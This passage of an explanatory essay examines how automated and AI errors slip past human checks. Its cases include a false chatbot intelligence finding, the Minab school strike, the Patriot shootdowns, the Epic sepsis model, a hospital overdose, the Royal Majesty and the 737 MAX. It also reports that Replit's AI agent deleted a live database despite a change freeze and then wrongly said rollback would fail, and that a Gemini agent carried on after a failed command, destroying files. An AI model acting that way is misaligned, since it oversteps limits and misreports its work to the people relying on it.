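A general "AI-assisted" stamp would probably do little good. It wouldn't show whether AI produced the finding or only formatted the report. Here the analyst used it for both, and the formatting would have been harmless if the finding had been sound. As more reports pass through AI tools, most would carry the stamp and readers would stop noticing it. A more useful label would sit beside the particular claim and show that an AI system inferred it and whether a person has since confirmed it from the original material. The label has to stay with the claim when someone shortens or reformats the report.

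### Why the late catch proves little

Officials checked the report before anyone did something irreversible. The process arguably worked, since the last moment before a commitment point is the most important time for a check, but catching the error so late suggests that the earlier checks were weak.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that two organisations each have three checks between an analysis and an action. In the sound organisation, each check catches 80% of the errors that reach it. In the weak one, the first two checks catch 20% each and the last catches half. The chance that a given error survives until the last check and is caught there is then

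sound: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%

weak: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32%

A last-minute catch is therefore ten times as likely in the weak organisation. If we initially thought an error was equally likely to come from either organisation, hearing of such a catch should make us about 91% sure that it came from the weak one. The weak organisation also lets another 32% of its errors through to action, compared with 0.8% for the sound one. So for every last-minute catch we hear about, we should expect roughly one error that nobody stopped.

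The military deserves credit for catching the error if its process requires someone to trace the intelligence to its origin before every boarding, but the catch was luck if one official just happened to be curious that day. CNN's sources gave some reason to suspect luck. They said that comparable errors had happened before and that there were no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the sources also warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking.

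If the chatbot had instead called a dangerous cargo harmless, the error would have been even harder to catch, because no aircraft would have taken off and no official would have had a reason to look again. The breast-screening readers made the same error of omission when the AI's prompts missed a cancer.

### The school at Minab

The information that led to the Minab strike had once been roughly accurate but was out of date. Satellite images from 2013 showed the site of the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, in southern Iran, inside the same compound as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American target database still listed the building as a military site.

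In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that this had no effect because the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop its targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the years, but nobody updated the entry.

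During those years, undoing the error meant changing one record. The analyst or any later reviewer could have pressed for that change. The people who ran the databases could have prevented this kind of error more generally. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

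As the war approached, the military had another chance to catch outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Analysts could not update all of the information before the strikes began. Commanders could still have removed unverified sites from the first day's list, or postponed those strikes until someone had checked. They could also have ordered target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable. US Central Command, which ran the operation, reviewed its targets beforehand, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether this included vetting.

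On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary that draws on a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

The cause seems to have been easy to find. One of CNN's sources said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, adding, "It was obviously old info." The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had released no results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to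 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Until the report is released, accounts of the strike rest on journalists' sources, and the official findings could change important details.

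The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If the fence was up by 2016, those images should have shown it. In that case, newer images would have helped less than examining the old ones properly or having a way to get the 2019 note into the database.

### How much of this was the AI's doing?

The military chose its targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's Claude model built into it. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. That does not show that the system suggested the school, or that a human planner without it would have left the school off the list. People had written the wrong entry years earlier and failed to correct it.

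The Los Angeles Times mainly blames the missed note and the unconnected systems. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, takes a similar view. He told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

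Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, alongside the flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. According to Erfan, the military relied on an AI system to do work that used to take human analysts hours. People in the targeting process reportedly also expected Maven to flag outdated data. Palantir denies that its software was to blame. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is stronger than the article, which lists several causes.

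These accounts can be reconciled. Maven may have processed the record as Palantir designed it to, and the military may still have relied on it too much. If planners believed that the software would catch old data, they had less reason to look for it themselves. A check that people wrongly trust can be worse than no check, because people know to compensate when there is none. In that case, the AI would have contributed to the disaster through what people assumed about it rather than through any false statement it produced.

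CNN's sources, however, said that warnings to re-verify did appear and that officials ignored them. Both accounts could be right. A notice that a record is ten years old could appear on hundreds of targets, and most of those buildings would still match the database. A notice that this building now had its own entrance, separate from the base, would have been much harder to dismiss. Planners may have seen many warnings about old records while expecting Maven to flag specific changes like the new entrance.

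Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from the case and want more AI. Software could compare the database with a public service such as Google Maps and flag any building that the database lists as military but the map lists as a school, and a person could then investigate. This is a good idea because the map would be independent evidence. But officials had already ignored one set of warnings, so a new warning would help only if somebody had to resolve it before the target could stay on the list.

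The pace of the campaign explains some of the haste. If re-verifying a target takes an analyst one hour, a team of 25 needs five working days to re-verify a thousand targets. The team could not do this in the middle of the first day, but the work could have started before the war, because the school had stood beside the base for years and the United States and Israel chose when to attack. Speed may be justified against a moving missile launcher, but the case for it is weak when the target is a fixed building in a ten-year-old record.

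Reviewing only the doubtful targets would have reduced the work further. If a fifth of the records were old enough to trigger a warning, the same team could have checked those in a day.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automated military systems misled their operators long before chatbots. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

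The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, since they covered many types of missile from around the world rather than the threat that Iraq posed. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the communication links that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

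Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned in training to trust its software. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone.

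### Where each error began

| Case | Where the error began | Why people missed it | What happened to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The chatbot's conclusion about the cargo | The standard format hid the chatbot | No common rule for verifying AI findings; a late check worked, perhaps by luck |
| Minab school, 2026 | An outdated target record | The 2019 note sat in an unconnected tool | Officials reportedly bypassed warnings to re-verify |
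| British Tornado, 2003 | The computer's classification | No identification reply, and a minute to decide | The identification equipment probably failed; the communication links were missing |

A remedy for one of these errors could easily have missed the others. A label on AI-produced claims might have stopped the ship operation within an hour, but it would not have helped the school, because people had produced the false record. A rule that no strike may rely on a record older than a year might have saved the school, but it would not have stopped the ship operation, which relied on recent intelligence. Neither measure would have helped the Tornado's crew, who needed the battery to wait before firing.

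Evidence from outside the system would have helped in all three cases, and somebody already had it or could have got it. The analyst had the manifest material, the 2019 note was on a government computer, and other units could have told the Patriot crew which friendly aircraft were returning. But the people about to act were not required to get that evidence first, or had no working way to get it.

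The cases differ most in how much time remained after the decision to act. Commanders had ordered the interception and aircraft were in the air, but officials could still cancel the boarding because the operation took time to assemble and nobody had yet boarded the ship. A missile strike leaves far less time to reconsider. The last dependable chance to save the school was before launch, when officials could still have checked the record or removed the building from the list.

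## What happened when automated systems misled hospitals, ships and airlines?

The public knows about the Chinese ship and the Minab strike mainly through unnamed officials. Civilian failures tend to leave better evidence, because hospitals store every order and accident investigators can test the equipment and question the crew. Four such failures involved a sepsis alarm, a drug order, a cruise ship and an airliner. Only the sepsis alarm came from a predictive model of the kind people now call AI. The other three followed fixed rules, but people relied on all four in much the same way. Like the military cases, these four can show how checks fail but not how often they fail.

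### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. With the threshold set at 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians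 would have to assess eight of them to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Doctors may have caught the cases that the model missed, and the study didn't measure whether its misses led to any deaths. But the model's alerts were seldom useful to them. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

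Hospitals had several reasons to switch the model on without testing it first. It ran inside software they already used, Epic's figures looked respectable, and federal agencies judged hospitals partly on sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. Hospitals might also have misread Epic's figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. He didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but it tested how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

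*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing mattered by recalculating the model's accuracy on 77,582 stays at the same hospital after removing the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
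| Only those before doctors had also ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Before the doctors acted, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop could reflect how little data exists early in a stay. But the model used antibiotics as an input, and Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order can raise the score. The resulting alert then looks like a second opinion that agrees with the doctor.

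A good result at one hospital is also weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC of the Epic sepsis model's first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. The model also did worse where a good alarm is most needed, since the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

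Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alerts remained common. When each health system set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's setting.

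The staff in this study were already acting on the new version's alerts, which makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so some patients may have been counted as sepsis cases partly because of the alert that predicted them. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions with the alerts hidden from staff, but the hospitals already depended on them.

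Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent test of the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham's hospitals. By the same definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89. But about two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients are fairly easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The second version is clearly better than the first, but it performs worse on the patients doctors are unsure about than it does overall. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

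Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality, so a hospital that waits for an alert passes its commitment point gradually. Each hospital's own records contained the evidence against the model. If a rule had kept the alerts off until a silent trial showed how many cases the model caught *before* doctors acted, hospitals would have found the weakness while no patient depended on the model.

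### An order for 38½ tablets

In July 2013, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills instead of one, as UCSF (2015) acknowledged. The boy, Pablo Garcia, was there for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF, later reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

The hospital required doctors to order drugs by body weight for any child under 40 kilograms, and Pablo weighed 38.6. The calculation gave slightly more than one tablet, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to re-enter the order as 160 milligrams, the amount in a single tablet. The doctor typed "160" without noticing that the unit was still milligrams *per kilogram*. The software multiplied 160 by 38.6 and ordered 6,176 milligrams, or 38½ tablets, which most accounts round up to 39.

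An overdose alert appeared on the doctor's screen and later on the pharmacist's, and both dismissed it. According to Wachter, pharmacists at the hospital saw alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 orders a month. MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), which lists the parts of his online account, describes one as being about alerts so common that staff learn to ignore them. A robot then packed the tablets as ordered, whereas a pharmacist counting them out by hand would probably have wondered why one boy needed so many.

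The last check was the nurse, Brooke Levitt, who thought the dose looked large. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the screen confirmed that the intended dose was 39 pills. She thought the boy might be in a research programme. He swallowed them all and had a seizure hours later, but survived.

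Skeptical Scalpel (2015) points out in *The downsides of automating health care* that the overdose got past several systems meant to prevent it. The barcode scan made matters worse by dispelling a justified doubt. A scan checks the drug in the nurse's hand against the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not a wrong order.

The commitment point came when Pablo swallowed the pills. Until then, anyone could have prevented the harm by asking the doctor how many tablets she wanted. A tired doctor who is asked "Is this order correct?" may glance at the same screen and say yes, but asking "How many tablets?" makes her state her intention without it.

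A fixed maximum dose would have made someone question the order. Wachter writes that the hospital had decided against such limits because many of its patients had rare diseases or were on research protocols that called for unusual doses. It was reasonable to worry about blocking legitimate orders, but the hospital could have set a high limit, such as ten times the usual dose. That would have blocked this order and few legitimate ones, and staff could have released those by phone.

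### A ship 17 miles from its map

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from a ship's speed and heading and ignores sideways drift from wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

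The receiver did signal the change, by chirping for one second and showing the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid. But the autopilot came from a different company, whose designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blanks or an unchanging position. They hadn't programmed the autopilot to check for the invalid mark, so it went on treating the estimates as satellite positions.

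The officers thought they had other ways to catch an error. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But both came from dead reckoning based on the same compass and speed readings, so they stayed close to each other however far the ship drifted. The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the electronic map when the captain came to the bridge and compared them.

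The captain also asked about buoys, which should have been a good independent check. The first marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy, and assumed it was the right one because the GPS showed the ship on course. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun had stopped him from identifying it by eye, but he didn't tell the captain this. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the captain he had because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Both answers depended on the GPS, although the captain thought they came from the officers' own observations.

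There was plenty of evidence that the ship was in the wrong place. It carried a second receiver, which used Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land. After the grounding, this receiver showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 that afternoon and found their positions about a mile apart. That is hard to believe if the Loran-C was working, since the ship must have been well over ten miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

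Lookouts reported unexpected lights and then discoloured water ahead, but the second officer took no action. The depth alarm could have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the harbour setting. A recorder at the back of the bridge had been printing impossible courses since the first afternoon.

For almost the whole voyage, the crew could have corrected the error by changing course, and the ship would have arrived somewhat later. At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered. The captain ran to the bridge, saw on the radar that Nantucket was less than ten miles away and ordered a hard right turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

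The cruise line required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but it didn't require them to use two sources. According to the navigator, the GPS and Loran-C positions should have been within a mile of each other near Bermuda and within about 500 metres near the American coast. The ship drifted by half a mile an hour on average, so if officers had been required to call the captain whenever the two positions differed by two miles, they would have had to call after about four hours. That would have left some 30 hours to fix the problem.

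A written rule could still have failed if it relied on the same officers. The company already told them to call the captain if they didn't sight a navigation mark on time, but the second officer instead said he had seen the buoy. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems automatically compare independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagree, and that alarms keep sounding until someone turns them off.

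### One sensor on the 737 MAX

An aircraft's wings stall, or lose lift, if they meet the air at too steep an angle. The Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose to measure this angle. Its engines are larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s. This tends to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. The original version of MCAS used only one of the two sensors on each flight.

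On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots kept bringing it back up until they lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 11 minutes after take-off. All 189 people aboard died.

The false reading also set off the stall warning on the captain's side and distorted his airspeed and altitude displays. A pilot facing several alarms might reasonably suspect several faults, or a real stall, when the cause was one sensor. The sensor on the other side was working. Boeing meant the cockpit to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on most MAX aircraft the warning didn't work, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with a display that airlines had to buy separately.

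The previous day, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely. Their report listed the faulty readings but not what they had done to keep control, so the next crew took off without knowing that switching off the motor had worked.

Boeing later added a rule that would have helped. MCAS now compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing only two sensors can't reveal which one is wrong, but that isn't necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

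### The decision to keep the MAX flying

The crew of Flight 610 had minutes to work out what was wrong, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, had months to decide what to do about the rest of the fleet. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for stopping unwanted nose-down movements. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

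In December, the FAA estimated that the old software would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody replaced it. The estimate assumed a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft over 45 years. A congressional committee made the analysis public a year later.

Fifteen crashes is an alarming number, but the same estimate could make a short delay look safe. If each aircraft flies for 25 years, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one per 8,000 aircraft-years. Airlines had roughly 350 of the aircraft that winter, which together would have flown about 125 aircraft-years in the four months or so before the second crash. That gives a crash risk of less than 2% for the period. Regulators who expected a software fix within months could have found that tolerable, especially once pilots had instructions.

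The weak point in the FAA's analysis was its assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the fault. By then, two crews were known to have faced it, and one had crashed. If 99% of crews could cope, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be about 2% (1 − 0.99²). This should have made the FAA doubt the 99% figure, although the comparison is a little unfair because nobody would have examined these flights if the second hadn't crashed.

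When Boeing designed MCAS, it had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and stop a fault, and the FAA had certified the aircraft on that basis. The later estimate of the danger relied on the same optimistic view of pilots, even though the crash had just called it into question.

On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people aboard died. The pilots had at first switched off the tail motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was going so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept it grounded for 20 months.

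Passengers were committed at each take-off, while the FAA could have lifted a grounding whenever it had good evidence that the aircraft was safe. The second crash would not have happened under a rule that grounds the fleet when one faulty part may have caused a fatal accident, and keeps it grounded until a single fault of that kind can no longer cause one. Following this rule would have been expensive, and it would sometimes ground a safe aircraft because investigators rarely know the cause of a crash in the first weeks. But it wouldn't have relied on a guess about how well a frightened crew would perform.

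### When several checks share one source

In all four cases, people had more than one reason to believe the system, but the reasons came largely from the same place.

| Case | What seemed to agree | What they had in common | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | The doctor's suspicion and the alert | The doctor's own orders | Earlier scores and outcomes in the hospital's records |
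| Overdose | The robot's count and the barcode scan | The mistaken order | The doctor's intention |
| *Royal Majesty* | The map, the hourly plots and the silent alarm | The same compass and speed readings | Loran-C, the depth of the water, the lights |
| 737 MAX | MCAS, the stall warning and the captain's displays | The left sensor | The right sensor |

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If two checks, like two reviewers, each miss 10% of errors, together they miss only 1% when their misses are unrelated, but 10% when they share a source and miss the same errors.

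Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. Suppose 1,000 false analyses reach two checks that share a source. The shared source causes both to miss the same 50, and each misses another 50 at random, so about 53 get through. A third check that uses the same source would stop only two or three of those. A third check unrelated to the other two would stop all but about five, even if it also missed 10% of errors. An organisation that responds to each failure by adding another sign-off on the same document is therefore likely to catch few additional errors.

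Some of the failed checks in these cases used independent sources. The overdose alerts, which compared the order with normal doses, were right, and the Loran-C apparently was too. But staff dismissed the alerts because they saw too many, and the ship's officers had no firm rule requiring them to look at the Loran-C. As at Minab, people could proceed without dealing with the evidence.

Two navigation systems could differ by a mile near Bermuda even when both were working properly, so an alarm set to sound at a 200-metre difference would have gone off constantly, and the crew would soon have learned to ignore it. The limit has to exceed the ordinary difference between the systems but still leave the crew time to act, so two miles would have been a sensible choice for that ship.

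Organisations can look for shared sources before anything goes wrong. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers assume that one part has failed and work out what every other part would do. The NTSB thought this would probably have exposed the flaws in the ship's bridge system. The purchasing department in the foundry example could do the same in an afternoon by assuming that the AI page is false and asking which later steps would give a different result. The weekly summary would stay the same, because the analyst copies it from the page, but the call to the foundry's bank would give a different result.

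## Which decisions can be undone, and when is it worth waiting?

A call to the foundry's bank could expose the false prediction, but the manufacturer can't make such a call before every decision. It hardly needs to call before pausing one order, which purchasing can restart the next morning, but it does need to call before signing a two-year contract. To choose which decisions to check, a firm has to know which ones it could reverse, and this is easy to misjudge.

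### Four measures of reversibility

The word "irreversible" is less clear than it sounds. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that the idea remains poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is irreversible in some sense. An organisation can be more precise by asking how much of the earlier situation it could restore, how fast, at what cost, and for how long undoing stays possible. For some ordinary actions, the answers might look like this:

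| Action | How much can be restored | How fast | At what cost | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing an order | Nearly everything | A day | A phone call | Until the supplier cuts staff or sells the capacity |
| Publishing an accusation | The page, but not what readers now believe | Minutes for the page, perhaps years for the reputation | A correction, possibly damages | Until the first reader sees it |
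| Dismissing an employee | The job, but perhaps not the trust | Weeks | Back pay and legal fees | Until the employee takes another job |
| Making a payment that settles | The money, if the recipient cooperates | Days to months | Staff time, possibly a lawsuit | Until the recipient spends it or disappears |

A published accusation can't be fully undone once a stranger has read it, even though deleting the web page takes seconds. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) studied *AI agents*, systems that carry out actions with software tools, and set three conditions for restoring a situation exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

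Dismissals and settled payments can't be reliably undone because reversing them takes someone else's cooperation. An employer can offer the job back, but the employee may refuse. Once a payment has settled, the money belongs to the recipient, and the sender usually has to ask for it back. A refund is a form of *compensation*, a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes an interface for controlling software agents, classifies completed settlements as irreversible. Its rollback screen marks the effects it can't reverse so that users don't assume the undo button covers everything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also calls an action irreversible when compensation is possible but costs too much. By that definition, the same contract can have different commitment points for a large firm and a small one, because the large firm may be able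 to afford compensation that the small one can't.

Undoing an action can cause new damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what somebody else had added since. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to sort out overlapping changes. A purchasing department that restores last week's supplier records could lose this week's invoices in the same way, and the potential loss grows the longer people keep working after the error.

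A second reviewer may well judge actions harder to undo than the first did. Waghmare and Sufi's register rates 536 software tools by how far people can undo their effects. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, 67 tools were re-rated as harder to undo and only six as easier. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to have a second person check any such list. That person should ask about consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file on one computer does not retract a release that has already gone out.

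### The Replit deletion

People can also give up on something they could still restore. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing an AI agent from the coding company Replit. Despite a freeze on changes, the agent deleted his live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

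The agent's claim about the rollback was a false AI analysis, and believing it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because the history needed to restore a database expires. Replit now lets customers restore a live database to any second in the past seven days by default. They can shorten that window to six hours, extend it to 28 days on some plans, or turn it off. Extending the window later doesn't bring back expired history. A customer who believed the agent and spent two weeks rebuilding the records by hand could therefore lose the chance to restore the database.

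Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback systems. He said it was also building a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation probably matters most, because it should keep development mistakes from reaching live data.

Lemkin's case also shows why recovery shouldn't depend on the system that made the mistake. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes a similar failure by Google's Gemini command-line agent. A user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and each move destroyed a file. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. A person with a backup could have restored them in minutes. Few agents have a built-in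 way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of continuously running systems, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that even fewer systems could undo outside effects such as payments.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out in the 1970s why postponing an irreversible decision can be worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that can be preserved now and developed later, but can't become wilderness again once it is developed. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, with two periods and an owner who learns the true benefits at the start of the second.

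Suppose the developed plot will be worth 60 in the second period, while the preserved plot will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. An owner who goes by averages compares 60 with 50 and develops at once. An owner who waits will keep the wilderness if it proves to be worth 100 and develop if it proves worthless, which gives an average of 80 (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60). The extra 20 is the *option value*. If *D* is the later value of developing and *P* the later value of preserving, it equals

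E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. It can't be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts can always make the choice they would have made beforehand. The result doesn't require the owner to dislike risk.

Henry reached the same conclusion in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), starting from a dispute over whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often. A purchasing manager makes a similar mistake if she signs the contract because the AI analysis is probably right, without asking what she could learn by waiting until Monday.

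Waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, so the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the owner did, but often it doesn't. The manufacturer won't find out how good the competitor's housings are by thinking about them for a month, and would learn more from a trial batch. Even when the decision-maker would learn something by waiting, acting at once is still right if the income lost in the meantime is greater than the option value.

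### When a check pays for itself

The same reasoning gives a price limit for checking an AI analysis. Suppose that an analysis is right with probability 0.9. Acting on it gains 100 if it is right and loses 600 if it is wrong, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. Acting at once is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30

A perfect check that costs 10 would stop every wrong action, so the value rises to

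0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80

Real checks miss things. One that catches 80% of false analyses, never stops a sound one and also costs 10 leaves a 2% chance of losing 600:

0.9 × 100 − 0.02 × 600 − 10 = 68

Now suppose the organisation can undo a mistake at a total cost of 50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is better than paying for either check.

| What the organisation does | A mistake costs 600 | A mistake costs 50 |
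|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 30 | 85 |
| Uses a perfect check | 80 | 80 |
| Uses a check that catches 80% | 68 | 79 |

Making the action reversible therefore adds 55 to the value of acting at once. Even the perfect check adds less than that when a mistake costs 600. A firm may gain more by negotiating an exit clause than by hiring another reviewer.

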